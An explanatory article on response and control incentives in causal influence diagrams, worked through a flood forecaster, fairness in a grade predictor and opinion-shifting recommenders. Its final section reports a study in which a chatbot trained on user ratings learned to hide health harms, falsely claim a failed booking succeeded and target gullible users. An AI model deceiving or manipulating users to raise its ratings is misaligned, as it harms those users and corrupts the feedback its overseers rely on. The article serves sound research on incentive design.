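# Response Incentives and Control Incentives: Tracking the World versus Steering It

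## The question and the causal diagrams used to ask it

A thermometer and a thermostat both respond to a room's temperature, but only the thermostat is meant to change it. AI safety research has two terms for this difference. An objective creates a *response incentive* on a variable when a system's output must depend on that variable for the system to do well by the objective. It creates a *control incentive* when the output's effect on the variable affects how well the system does. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) introduced both terms. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gave the definitions now in use and the fuller name *instrumental control incentive*.

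Designers want some of these dependencies and not others. An AI system should respond to its shutdown button, but a model that predicts applicants' grades for a university should not respond to their race, even indirectly through the school they attended. For control, Everitt and colleagues discuss a recommender that picks posts to maximise clicks. Its designers want it to match posts to a user's interests, but the same objective can also reward it for shifting the user's opinions to get clicks more easily.

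A forecaster has to track the weather to do its job, and a route planner has to track the roads. Does that make their objectives about the world? Call an objective *output-directed* if it concerns only what the system outputs for a given input, and *world-directed* if it concerns states of the world beyond that output. A forecaster's score looks output-directed because only the forecast is graded, but computing the score requires checking what the weather did. How to classify the score depends on what "concerns" requires, which is disputed. The test in one online *FAQ*, on what its writer calls goal agnosticism, is whether a system has unconditional preferences about external world states. This is much stricter than asking whether the world enters the score anywhere.

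Part of the difficulty is that a loss function measures the mismatch between a belief and the world, and changing either one can reduce it. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes the same symmetry in active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which perception changes the belief to fit the world and action changes the world to fit the goal. Abram Demski's 2019 essay *Partial Agency* describes the pursuit of truth as optimisation in one direction only, where the believer changes the belief when it disagrees with the world. But an instruction to be accurate does not, on its face, rule out making the world easier to predict.

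The question matters in practice for the proposal to build *tool AI*, which informs or computes for its users and does not pursue outcomes of its own. The term dates from 2012, when Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, complained that a research organisation assumed advanced AI would be an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one for the user to take or ignore. In his account, a tool and an agent can both start by calculating, from a fixed set of data, which action would maximise some parameter. The agent then takes that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for a person to read.

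Newer proposals implement the same idea differently. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world from observations instead of acting in it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops its central component, a predictor that is indifferent to which outcomes its predictions bring about. The paper distinguishes honestly predicting the consequences of actions from making predictions in order to influence outcomes. All of these designs must respond to the world to be useful. If responding were enough to make an objective world-directed, such a tool would be impossible by definition. If it is not enough, a system could track the world without steering it, and the challenge would be to ensure that it never starts to steer.

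### A causal model of a river

Correlation cannot distinguish tracking from steering because it has no direction. Causal models are designed to make such distinctions. A thermometer's reading and the room's temperature rise and fall together, but warming the bulb in your hand raises the reading without warming the room, whereas warming the room raises both. In a similar example from Levine, seeing smoke makes a fire more probable, but running a smoke machine need not.

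Everitt and colleagues follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl in using *structural causal models*. Such a model contains the variables of interest, a function for each that determines its value from other variables, and background variables with a probability distribution over them. All the randomness comes from the background variables, so once their values are set, every other value can be calculated.

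Take a river. A storm upstream ($S$) has probability 0.3. A gauge ($O$) reports correctly 90% of the time whether there was a storm. A flood ($Y$) follows exactly when there was a storm. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the functions are

$$S=\varepsilon^S, \qquad O=\begin{cases}S & \text{if } \varepsilon^O=0\\ 1-S & \text{if } \varepsilon^O=1\end{cases}, \qquad Y=S.$$

Here $\varepsilon^S$ is the randomness in the weather and equals 1 with probability 0.3. The gauge's error, $\varepsilon^O$, equals 1 with probability 0.1, independently of the weather. The graph of the model has an arrow from one variable to another whenever the second variable's function uses the first, so the arrows here are $S \to O$ and $S \to Y$. The arrows cannot form a loop.

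An *intervention*, written $\mathrm{do}(X=x)$, replaces the function for $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves every other function unchanged. On a dry night when the gauge works, both background variables are 0, and so are $S$, $O$ and $Y$. Under $\mathrm{do}(S=1)$, the gauge reports a storm and the river floods. Under $\mathrm{do}(O=1)$, which amounts to emptying a bucket into the gauge, the gauge reports a storm but the river does not flood. Both interventions keep the background variables from that night, so we can ask what would have happened that night if one thing had been different. The formal definitions of the two incentives rely on such comparisons. A *soft* intervention replaces a variable's function with another function instead of a constant, as when an engineer installs a gauge that errs 1% of the time.

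### Adding a decision and a score

A *causal influence diagram* is a causal graph of a situation in which a system makes choices. It has three kinds of nodes: decision nodes represent the choices, utility nodes represent the components of the system's score, and structure nodes (often called chance nodes) represent everything else. Utility nodes have no outgoing arrows. An arrow into a decision node is an *information link*, which means that the system can use the value of the node at the arrow's tail when it makes that decision.

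In the river example, the decision ($D$) is a forecast of "flood" or "no flood", and the score ($U$) is 1 if the forecast matches the outcome and 0 otherwise.

| Node | Kind | How it gets its value |
|---|---|---|
| $S$, storm upstream | structure | 1 with probability 0.3 |
| $O$, gauge reading | structure | equals $S$ with probability 0.9 |
| $D$, forecast | decision | a policy chooses it, given $O$ |
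| $Y$, flood | structure | equals $S$ |
| $U$, score | utility | 1 if $D$ matches $Y$, otherwise 0 |

The graph has the storm on the left and the score on the right, with two routes between them. The upper route runs through the gauge and the forecast, $S \to O \to D \to U$. The lower one runs through the flood, $S \to Y \to U$. There are no other arrows. The forecast's only information link comes from the gauge, so the forecaster sees neither the storm nor the flood.

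Every node except the decision already has a function. A *policy* is a function for the decision. It takes the information available at the decision, plus optional private randomness, and returns a choice. Adding a policy turns the diagram into an ordinary structural causal model, so its expected score can be calculated. An *optimal policy* is any policy with the highest expected score.

The forecaster has four policies that use no randomness. Repeating the gauge scores 0.9 on average, since the forecast is right exactly when the gauge is. Always forecasting "no flood" scores 0.7, always forecasting "flood" scores 0.3, and contradicting the gauge scores 0.1. Mixing these policies at random only averages their scores, so repeating the gauge is the one optimal policy. The example has a single decision, as do all the diagrams in Everitt and colleagues' analysis. This setting still covers supervised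 learning (training on examples with known answers) and the choice of one overall policy for a task with many steps.

Nothing so far requires the forecaster to deliberate, since an engineer could write its policy or a training process could find it. Whether it deliberates matters when the world changes. Levine imagines connecting a thermostat's output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. Whenever the temperature drops, the thermostat increases its output and makes the room colder still. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts a system as an agent if it would change its policy when the effects of its actions changed. By that definition, a thermostat is an agent only when considered together with its designers, who would have built it differently if they had known about the swap. The paper applies the same definition to machine learning, where a frozen policy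 usually isn't an agent but the training process that produced it is.

The forecaster behaves the same way. If the gauge's output is reversed after training, a policy of repeating the gauge is wrong 90% of the time. If it is reversed before training, training produces a policy of contradicting the gauge, which again scores 0.9. In an introduction to causal models, Hammond, Everitt and colleagues call the change after training a *post-policy* intervention and the change before training a *pre-policy* intervention. Response incentives concern post-policy interventions, in which the policy stays fixed and only the decision can change.

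### Paths for influence and paths for information

A *directed path* is a chain of arrows that all point the same way, and one variable can influence another only along such a path. The storm has a directed path to the forecast, through the gauge. The forecast $D$ has a directed path only to the score, so it cannot affect the flood $Y$.

Information, unlike causal influence, can flow in either direction along an arrow. Rain and wet ground are evidence of each other, as Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out in a companion introduction to incentives. Similarly, the gauge has no effect on the flood, but its reading is strong evidence about whether a flood will occur. A report of a storm raises the probability of a flood from 0.3 to about 0.79 (0.27 divided by 0.34), and a report of no storm lowers it to about 0.05.

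*d-separation* is the test for whether information can get from one variable to another once some further variables are known. It checks whether every path between the two is blocked, ignoring which way the arrows point. Knowing $B$ blocks a path if $B$ is the middle link in a chain, $A \to B \to C$, or a common cause, $A \leftarrow B \to C$. If $B$ is a common effect, $A \to B \leftarrow C$, called a *collider*, it blocks the path unless $B$ or something downstream of it is known. If every path is blocked, the two variables are d-separated and therefore independent, given what is known, in every model with that graph.

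The gauge example illustrates both rules. The storm is a common cause of the gauge reading and the flood, $O \leftarrow S \to Y$, so the reading is informative about the flood to anyone who does not know whether there was a storm. Once that person knows, the reading adds nothing. To show the collider, we can add the gauge's error as a separate node with an arrow into $O$, alongside the arrow from $S$. Storms and gauge errors are independent, but they become dependent once we know that the gauge indicates a storm. The probability of a storm is then 0.79, and it falls to zero if a technician finds that the gauge erred tonight.

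### Why incentives refer to all optimal policies

Carey and colleagues explain that incentives are useful because they let an analyst predict a system's behaviour, though imperfectly, without knowing how the system works. The analyst only needs to know that it is "smart enough" to do what serves its goal. But several policies may serve that goal equally well, and a feature that only some of them have could come from an accident of training. A feature that all optimal policies share comes from the objective and the environment together, so both definitions require the relevant condition to hold under every optimal policy.

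If the gauge is right 70% of the time instead of 90%, repeating its reading scores 0.7, and so does always forecasting "no flood". Both policies are optimal, but only the first depends on the reading. A system trained on this objective might learn either one, so there is no incentive to respond to the gauge, even if a particular system happens to do so. At 60% accuracy, ignoring the gauge is strictly better. The reading is still informative, since a report of a storm raises the probability of a flood from 0.3 to about 0.39, but "no flood" remains the better forecast whatever the gauge reports.

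The gauges with 90%, 70% and 60% accuracy all belong to the same graph, so the graph alone does not determine whether an incentive is present. Everitt and colleagues therefore say that a model *has* an incentive when the definition holds with that model's functions and probabilities, and that a graph *admits* an incentive when at least one model with that graph has it. The flood graph admits a response incentive on the gauge because the model with the 90% gauge has one, although the other two models do not.

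A negative verdict is more useful to a designer than a positive one. If a graph does not admit an incentive, no choice of numbers can produce it, so a designer can rule it out from a sketch of the system before measuring anything. Everitt and colleagues prove that their graphical tests are exact, meaning that they flag an incentive on a variable if and only if some model with that graph has one. A positive verdict is weaker because it does not establish whether the incentive is present in the case at hand or how strong it is compared with others.

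Either verdict is reliable only if the diagram's arrows are correct. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the analyst must already know the causal relationships, although many of them follow from design choices, and that relationships that change over time are hard to represent in a diagram. In the flood graph, most of the risk of error comes from omitting the arrow $D \to Y$. This omission amounts to a factual claim that nothing anyone does on hearing the forecast affects whether there is a flood.

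## How a decision comes to depend on a variable

A forecaster that repeats its gauge will change its forecast if someone empties a bucket into the gauge. To define a response incentive, Everitt and colleagues compare a policy's decisions with and without such an intervention. Let $D(\varepsilon)$ be the decision that a policy makes when the background variables have the values $\varepsilon$. Let $D_x(\varepsilon)$ be the decision that the same policy makes, with the same background values, under the intervention $\mathrm{do}(X=x)$. The policy *responds* to $X$ if

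$$D_x(\varepsilon)\neq D(\varepsilon)\quad\text{for at least one } x \text{ and one } \varepsilon,$$

and there is a response incentive on $X$ if every optimal policy responds to $X$.

This definition requires every optimal policy to respond to $X$, but a policy counts as responding even if its decision changes under only one intervention on $X$, on one night.

With the 90% gauge, repeating the reading is the only optimal policy, so it is the only one to check. On a dry night when the gauge works, the forecast is "no flood". It changes to "flood" under $\mathrm{do}(O=1)$, and also under $\mathrm{do}(S=1)$ because the storm changes the reading. So there is a response incentive on both the gauge and the storm, even though the forecaster never observes the storm.

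*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) extends the definition to soft interventions and to sets of variables. Sets are useful when a system has redundant sources of information. Suppose two screens display the same gauge reading. One optimal policy uses only the left screen and another uses only the right, so neither screen has a response incentive by itself. But no optimal policy can ignore both screens, so the pair does have a response incentive.

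### Testing a graph

The graphical test avoids having to find the optimal policies. It starts from the question of which observations a system could put to use.

An observation is *material* if removing its information link lowers the best attainable expected score. Without the gauge, the forecaster's best score falls from 0.9 to 0.7, so the gauge is material.

The corresponding property of a graph is whether an observation is *requisite*, meaning that it may help the decision given everything else the system observes. The test for a response incentive on a variable $X$ has three steps:

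1. For each observation, check whether it is d-separated from the score, given the decision and all the other observations. If it is, the observation is not requisite. (If the score has several components, only those downstream of the decision count.)
2. Delete the information links from all observations that are not requisite. The graph that remains is the *minimal reduction*.
3. Look for a directed path from $X$ to the decision in the minimal reduction. The graph admits a response incentive on $X$ if and only if there is such a path.

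In the flood graph, the gauge is the only observation, and two paths connect it to the score. The path $O \to D \to U$ runs through the decision, so knowing the decision blocks it. The path $O \leftarrow S \to Y \to U$ is open because the forecaster does not see the storm or the flood. The gauge is therefore requisite, and there is nothing to delete. The gauge and the storm have directed paths to the forecast, which matches the incentives in the 90% model.

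*Incentives from a causal perspective* (Everitt, Fox and colleagues) gives an example of a link that does need deleting. A man decides whether to water his lawn after seeing the weather forecast and noticing whether his newspaper has arrived. The newspaper can affect the grass only through his decision and carries no other information about it, so the link from the newspaper to his decision is deleted.

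Whether an observation is requisite depends on what else the system observes. Suppose the forecaster gets a radar that shows the storm, $S$. Observing $S$ blocks the path $O \leftarrow S \to Y \to U$, so the gauge is no longer requisite. The test deletes the gauge's link to the decision, and no choice of numbers can then produce a response incentive on the gauge.

The opposite can also happen. Suppose the forecaster has a fault light instead of the radar, and the light comes on exactly when the gauge is wrong. The light alone carries no information about the weather, so a forecaster who sees only the light still scores 0.7. With both the light and the gauge, the forecaster can tell for certain whether there is a storm, and the score rises to 1. The light is requisite only because the forecaster also sees the gauge reading, which is a collider between the storm and the fault. Observing this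 collider opens a path from the light to the score.

The fault light example also shows that a graph can admit an incentive that a particular model lacks. If someone switches the light on while the gauge is working, the forecast flips, so there is a response incentive on the light. If the gauge develops a fault, the reading flips and the light comes on, so the forecaster reverses the reading and the forecast stays the same. Two directed paths lead from the fault to the forecast, but with these functions their effects cancel, so there is no response incentive on the fault.

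### Why the test is exact

The test is *sound* if it never rules out an incentive that some model with the graph has. Carey and colleagues prove that it is sound by constructing an optimal policy that does not respond to $X$. Suppose the minimal reduction has no directed path from $X$ to the decision. Then none of the observations that $X$ can influence are requisite. Any optimal policy can be modified to act as if those observations always had the same values, chosen from values that can actually occur. Given the decision and the remaining observations, the ignored ones carry no information about the score, so the modified policy scores just as well. It is therefore also optimal, and it does not respond to $X$.

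The test examines observations one at a time, but the modified policy ignores several at once, so the argument requires them to be redundant as a group. Individual redundancy does not always guarantee this, since each of the two screens is redundant given the other, yet ignoring both makes the decision worse. The screens are redundant in this way because the model's functions make them exact copies, which the graph alone does not imply. Both are requisite in the graph because another model with the same graph could give them different errors. When d-separation shows that several observations are individually redundant, they are also redundant as a group.

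The test is *complete* if, whenever it finds a path, some model with the graph has the incentive. Here the proof builds such a model around a coin toss. Let $Z$ be the result of a fair coin, $-1$ or $1$. The system chooses $D$ from $-1$, $0$ and $1$, and its score is $U = D\cdot Z$, so it gains a point for guessing correctly and loses one for guessing wrongly. It makes an observation

$$W = X\cdot Z\cdot c,$$

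where $X$ is normally 1 and $c$ is a sign, $-1$ or $1$, that the system can work out from its other observations. The policy $D = W\cdot c$ recovers the coin and always scores $X\cdot Z^2\cdot c^2 = 1$, the maximum.

If $X$ is set to 0, the observation $W$ also becomes 0 and the system has no information about the coin, so every policy has an expected score of 0. But $X$ affects the score only through the decision, so an optimal policy that made the same decisions as before would still score 1. At least some of its decisions must therefore change. The same reasoning applies to every optimal policy, so there is a response incentive on $X$. Here $X$ is like the power switch on an instrument, and $c$ is like the fault light because it decodes a signal that is meaningless alone. In the full proof, each variable has a separate component for each path through it, so signals on crossing paths do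 not interfere.

Carey explains why such a construction is necessary. If an observation and the score are not d-separated, they are statistically dependent in some model, but the dependence may not affect which decision is best. The 60% gauge from the flood example, for instance, is informative but doesn't change the best decision. The criterion for requisite observations dates from the late 1990s, but Carey knows of no correct proof of its completeness before the one by Everitt and colleagues, which Lee and Bareinboim found independently.

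### Tracking a flood without responding to it

In the flood graph, the flood's only outgoing arrow goes to the score. There is no directed path from the flood to the forecast, so no model with this graph has a response incentive on the flood. The forecast and the flood agree 90% of the time, but the forecast is made first, so the flood cannot affect it. If a dam bursts on a dry night, an intervention written $\mathrm{do}(Y=1)$, the gauge still shows no storm and the forecast is still "no flood".

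The forecast and the river agree because the storm affects both. If someone could cause a storm upstream, the forecast would usually change along with the river, but a burst dam would change only the river. The forecaster tracks floods only as long as storms cause them, and nobody can tell from its accuracy in ordinary weather when a flood will have another cause.

Suppose instead that the instrument is a float in the street, which rises when the street floods. The arrows are now $S \to Y \to O \to D$. The float is still right 90% of the time, and the street still floods exactly when there is a storm. Every combination of storm, flood, reading and forecast therefore has the same probability as before, and the best score is still 0.9. But a burst dam now raises the float and changes the output, so there is a response incentive on the flood. No record of past nights could distinguish this flood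 detector from the forecaster. Carey gives a more abstract pair of models whose probabilities are identical under every policy but which differ in the direction of one arrow, and a response incentive is possible in only one of them.

Response incentives therefore capture only part of what people mean by tracking. They cover the causes that a system's output responds to, but not future events that the output predicts. A forecaster can predict an event very accurately without having a response incentive on it.

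### Wanting to know and being able to respond

Seeing the flood in advance would still help the forecaster. The *value of information* of a variable is how much the best attainable expected score rises if the system observes the variable before deciding. For an observation the system already has, this value is positive exactly when the observation is material. For other variables, the analyst adds an information link from the variable to the decision and compares the best expected scores with and without it. The variable cannot be downstream of the decision, because the new link would then create a loop.

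| Variable | Best score without observing it | Best score when observing it | Value of information | Response incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | yes |
| Storm | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | yes |
| Flood | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | no |

The forecaster keeps its gauge in the rows for the storm and the flood. These two variables are equally valuable to observe because each determines the right forecast. But only the storm already influences the forecast through the gauge.

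Carey and colleagues introduced response incentives partly because earlier incentive concepts ignored what a system is able to do. They describe a pilot whose altitude sensors are irreparably broken. Knowing the altitude would be very valuable to the pilot, since a safe course depends on it. But the altitude can no longer affect the pilot's decisions, so the pilot does nothing differently if the plane loses height. An analyst who predicted the flight from what the pilot would like to know would wrongly expect the pilot to correct the plane's course.

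The same gap can appear without a broken instrument. In another example, a lecturer decides whether to put a lecture online. The number of students who will be ill affects attendance, but the lecturer cannot find it out in advance, so student illness has value of information but no response incentive.

### Responding to something not worth knowing

The reverse is also possible, as in the hypothetical example of the university's grade predictor. Its inputs are an applicant's gender and high school. Race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of their education, and education determines their grade at university. Gender has no effect on any of these. The predictor's score is its accuracy, which depends on the predicted and actual grades.

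Take the observations first. Gender's only outgoing arrow leads to the prediction, so gender is not requisite and its link goes. High school is requisite because it carries information about education and therefore about the grade. The minimal reduction then contains the path

$$\text{race} \to \text{high school} \to \text{predicted grade},$$

so the graph admits a response incentive on race.

Race has no value of information here, however, because observing it would add nothing to what the high school already reveals about the grade. Inferring an applicant's race would therefore not improve the system's predictions, even though they can depend on race. This assumes that race affects grades only through the school. If race also affected grades in another way, observing it could help. Observing education, by contrast, would improve the predictions, but education has no directed path to them.

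To connect this to fairness, Everitt and colleagues use *counterfactual fairness*, which Kusner and colleagues introduced in 2017. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) explains the criterion as follows: a prediction about a person is fair if it would have been the same had the person's sensitive attribute been different. Formally, for a policy $\pi$, a sensitive attribute with actual value $a$ and any alternative value $a'$,

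$$P_\pi(D_{a'}=d\mid \mathrm{pa},a)=P_\pi(D=d\mid \mathrm{pa},a)$$

for every decision $d$, where $\mathrm{pa}$ stands for the values that the system observed. Both sides use what is known about the actual applicant to update the probabilities of the background variables. The left side then changes the attribute and recalculates everything downstream, including the high school.

The theorem is that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if there is a response incentive on that attribute. The "only if" direction holds because, without a response incentive, some optimal policy never changes its decision when the attribute changes. Its decision probabilities therefore stay the same, so it is counterfactually fair.

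For the other direction, suppose some optimal policy is fair, though it may choose at random. Fairness implies that the policy has the same set of possible decisions whether the attribute is changed or not. We can put all decisions in a fixed order and define a new policy that always takes the first decision in this set. The new policy is still optimal, because an optimal policy only randomises among equally good decisions. It also makes the same choice with and without the change, so it does not respond to the attribute, and there is no response incentive.

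This separates unfairness that is possible from unfairness that the objective rewards. Kusner and colleagues had already shown that a prediction is fair if it uses only variables not downstream of the sensitive attribute. In the grade example, a predictor can be unfair with respect to gender or race, since both have a directed path to the prediction in the original graph. But an optimal predictor can ignore gender, so the objective does not require a trained predictor to favour one gender, whereas it may be the cause if the predictor favours one race.

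Carey suggests removing the predictor's access to the high school, which eliminates the path from race. In this small example, that leaves only gender, which doesn't help predict grades, so the predictor can do no better than predict the same grade for every applicant. A real university would have other inputs, but it would need to check each of them in the same way.

It is also debatable whether every response to race is unfair. Carey and colleagues cite the objection that an effect may be acceptable if it passes through a legitimate factor, as when a predictor of car accidents uses a driver's address, which race influences. A refinement called path-specific counterfactual fairness counts only effects along pathways that someone has judged unfair. Carey and colleagues also suggest that an attribute might count as a problem only if it has both a response incentive and value of information.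 The grade predictor would pass that test, because knowing race would not improve its predictions. But a rejected applicant who would have been admitted as a member of another race might still consider the decision unfair.

### How much a positive result establishes

A response incentive can exist even when responding improves the score very little. If the gauge is right 71% of the time, repeating it scores 0.71 and ignoring it scores 0.7. The gain is 0.01, compared with 0.2 for the 90% gauge. Repeating the reading is still the only optimal policy in both cases, so the forecast follows either gauge equally closely. But training could easily fail to find an improvement of 0.01, so we can be much less confident that a real system will respond to the worse gauge.

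Carey points out that nobody has established how often a model has an incentive that its graph admits. One possible approach is to imitate the known result that variables which are not d-separated are dependent in almost all models.

The forecaster example suggests that this will not work for response incentives in general. Always forecasting "no flood" is an optimal policy for any gauge accuracy from 30% to 70%, so there is no response incentive across two fifths of the possible range. Below 30%, the best policy is to contradict the gauge. This result depends on requiring a yes-or-no forecast. Suppose the forecaster instead gives a probability of flooding, and its penalty is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, coded as 1 for a flood and 0 for no flood. The best forecast is then the probability of flooding given the reading. This changes with the reading unless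 the gauge is right exactly half the time, so almost every gauge creates a response incentive.

A response can also be wrong. On the one night in ten when the gauge errs, a storm makes it report "no storm", so causing a storm on such a night changes the forecast from "flood" to "no flood". The forecast responds in the wrong direction, but the definition still counts this as a response. By the same definition, an AI system that worked faster whenever someone pressed its shutdown button would be responding to the button. Everitt, Fox and colleagues acknowledge that the graphical analysis only distinguishes responding from not responding, and they leave it to future work to determine when a response is appropriate.

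*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which following an instrument differs from following the weather. An AI system answers questions about the weather from a station's reports. The station's anemometer, which measures wind speed, jams and always shows no wind. If the system's score depends on agreement with a different station, a system that learns of the fault and adapts well will stop repeating the report and instead estimate the wind from the other measurements or from how windy the place usually is. If the score depends only on stating the reported measurement correctly, "no wind" remains the right answer.

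A frozen policy cannot adapt like this. If the river gauge jams at "storm" after training, the policy keeps repeating the reading because training rewarded it for doing so, and it is right on only 30% of nights.

Even correct answers during training may not show what a system is following. Friedl and colleagues also ask their weather system about sunshine, which neither it nor its developers observe directly. An honest system would report its best estimate of the sunshine, while another might give whatever answer its human evaluators would judge to be true. Both can respond to sunshine because it affects the measurements they use. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest system, even if all the feedback during training is correct.

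## How a decision comes to shape a variable

A forecaster that could prevent every flood could forecast "no flood" every night and always be right. The *value of control* of a variable measures gains of this kind. It is how much the best attainable expected score rises if the system can choose how the variable behaves as well as its own policy. For Everitt and colleagues, a variable $X$ has positive value of control if

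$$\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]\;<\;\max_{\pi,\,g^X}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U_{g^X}],$$

where $\pi$ is a policy and $g^X$ is a new function for $X$ that uses only the inputs $X$ already had.

With the 90% gauge, the left side is 0.9. A system that could also choose the function for the flood could keep the street dry every night and score 1, so the flood's value of control is 0.1. Flooding the street every night and forecasting "flood" would also score 1, because the score only rewards agreement between the forecast and the river. The storm has the same value of control, since preventing storms prevents floods. The gauge does too, because making it accurate gives the forecaster better information without changing the river.

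Controlling the flood adds less value as the forecaster becomes more accurate. Full control always raises the score to 1, so the gain is 0.3 with a gauge that is 70% accurate, 0.1 with one that is 90% accurate, and zero with a perfect one.

A graph admits positive value of control on $X$ if and only if the minimal reduction has a directed path from $X$ to the score. The man with the lawn shows why the test uses the minimal reduction, which deletes the link from the newspaper to his decision. Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out that controlling the newspaper is therefore worth nothing to him, though controlling the weather could be worth a lot.

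### What the system is able to change

A chess player wins at once if the opponent resigns, so the resignation has positive value of control. But if no move can make the opponent resign, this value doesn't help predict the player's next move. Carey and colleagues use this example to criticise an earlier concept, the *intervention incentive*, which was another term for positive value of control. It included outcomes that a system could not bring about, and so overstated the incentives that shape the system's policy. They replaced it with the *control incentive*, which requires the system's decision to affect the variable and the variable to affect the score.

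To define this incentive, we need to isolate the part of a decision's effect that passes through one variable. Suppose a recommender can show a user political or neutral posts. Political posts make this user angry, and neutral posts leave the user calm. The number of clicks per ten posts depends on both the posts and the user's mood:

| | Angry user | Calm user |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts | 8 | 5 |
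| Neutral posts | 8 | 6 |

In practice the recommender can get 8 clicks (political posts, angry user) or 6 (neutral posts, calm user), so political posts are optimal. To find out how much of the result passes through the user's mood, we make a calculation in three steps:

1. Work out what the mood would be if the recommender showed neutral posts. The user would be calm.
2. Go back to the optimal decision, political posts, but give the user the mood from step 1.
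3. Calculate the score. A calm user who sees political posts clicks 5 times.

This is a *nested counterfactual*, because the answer to one hypothetical question (what would the mood be?) becomes the input to another (how many clicks would there be?). We write $U_{X_d}$ for the score when $X$ takes the value that decision $d$ would give it and the actual decision determines everything else. There is a control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

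$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}\mid \mathrm{pa}]\neq\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U\mid \mathrm{pa}]$$

for some alternative decision $d$ and some observed values $\mathrm{pa}$. In the example, 5 differs from 8, so there is a control incentive on the user's mood. The 2020 definition lets the observed values differ from one optimal policy to another, while the 2021 definition attaches the incentive to one particular set of them.

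Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the same comparison by imagining two copies of the system's decision. One copy affects the world only through $X$, and the other has all the remaining effects. If changing the first copy changes the score, there is a control incentive on $X$.

### The test for a control incentive

A graph admits a control incentive on $X$ if and only if it has a directed path from the decision to the score that passes through $X$ or ends there:

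$$D \to \cdots \to X \to \cdots \to U.$$

The test never misses an incentive, because without such a path the two sides of the definition are equal. If the decision has no directed path to $X$, step 1 returns the value $X$ already had. If $X$ has no directed path to the score, step 2 changes $X$ but the score stays the same.

This argument does not require the policy to be optimal, so it also covers policies that training finds by accident. If a decision has no directed path to a variable, no policy can affect that variable. If the decision has a path to the variable but the variable has no path to the utility, a policy may still affect the variable as a side effect that the objective does not reward. The absence of a response incentive is a weaker guarantee than the absence of a path from the decision. The grade predictor, for example, has no incentive to respond to gender, but a badly trained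 predictor could still do so.

The other half of the proof constructs a model for any graph that has the path. The system chooses 0 or 1, and each later variable on the path copies the one before it, so the score equals the choice. All variables off the path are always 0. The only optimal decision is 1. If $X$ instead takes the value it would have had under decision 0, the score falls from 1 to 0, so there is a control incentive on $X$.

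In this model, $X$ has no value of control because the system already gets the highest possible score without setting $X$ directly. Value of control depends on what *further* control would add, while a control incentive depends on what the system's existing influence contributes. A system with perfect control over a variable can therefore have a strong control incentive on it even though it would gain nothing from more control.

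Any graph that admits a control incentive on a variable also admits positive value of control on it. This is because a path that leaves the decision cannot return to it without forming a loop, so the path contains no information links and stays intact in the minimal reduction.

### Original and influenced opinions

Everitt and colleagues' diagram of a recommender has separate nodes for the user's opinions before and after seeing the posts. The original opinions shape a model of the user, which the recommender consults when it chooses posts. The posts and the original opinions determine the influenced opinions, and the posts and the influenced opinions determine the clicks. The longest path is

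$$\text{original opinions}\to\text{user model}\to\text{posts}\to\text{influenced opinions}\to\text{clicks}.$$

Every variable here except the decision can have positive value of control. The recommender might get more clicks if the user had arrived with different opinions, or if the user model were more accurate. But the posts can affect only the influenced opinions and the clicks, so only those two can have a control incentive. The designers want the incentive on clicks but not the one on influenced opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest that clicks may be easier to predict when a user is more emotional, which would reward the recommender for showing posts that provoke strong emotions.

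Whether posts change opinions is an empirical question. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) note that earlier work found such shifts, and they study what users can do about them. In their mathematical model, users who know that content influences them can prevent or limit the shift by consuming less of that content, which would weaken the arrow from posts to opinions. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) proposes that designers instead target the arrow from opinions to the score.

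A recommender can also manipulate users without a control incentive to do so. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a recommender that knows whether a user prefers comedy or drama. It can show comedy, drama or something addictive, and the user watches anything that is addictive or matches the preference. The recommender can get the highest possible score either by always matching the preference or by always showing addictive content.

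Suppose we add a variable for whether the user gets hooked, on the path from content to watching. The addictive policy gets its score through this variable, but the matching policy would score just as well without it. A control incentive must be present under every optimal policy, so there is none on getting hooked. Training could still produce the addictive policy, because the objective does not favour either policy. We can see this risk in the graph, which has a path from the content through getting hooked to the score.

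### Training a language model on user ratings

The same structure appears when a chatbot learns from its users' ratings, because its replies can change what the users believe or do before they rate it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a chatbot learns in this situation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, and mostly used the same model to play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot to give more replies like those rated thumbs up and fewer like those rated thumbs down, then ran another round with the updated chatbot. The conversations began from about 128,000 different prompts in four kinds of setting.

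In one setting, users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. The chatbot's advice therefore affected the rating through the user's action. The chatbot learned to leave out the negative consequences, which greatly increased the share of users who took the harmful action.

In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed, but the user could not see the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to raise doubts about the trip. The variable on the path was the user's belief about the booking, or their wish to travel. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, although the original model had behaved well in almost all of the settings.

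The chatbot also learned whom to manipulate. In conversations modelled on therapy, Williams and colleagues made some users gullible and dependent on the chatbot, and the rest independent. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving the others appropriate advice. In the diagram's terms, the replies *responded* to a trait the user already had in order to *control* the rating that followed.

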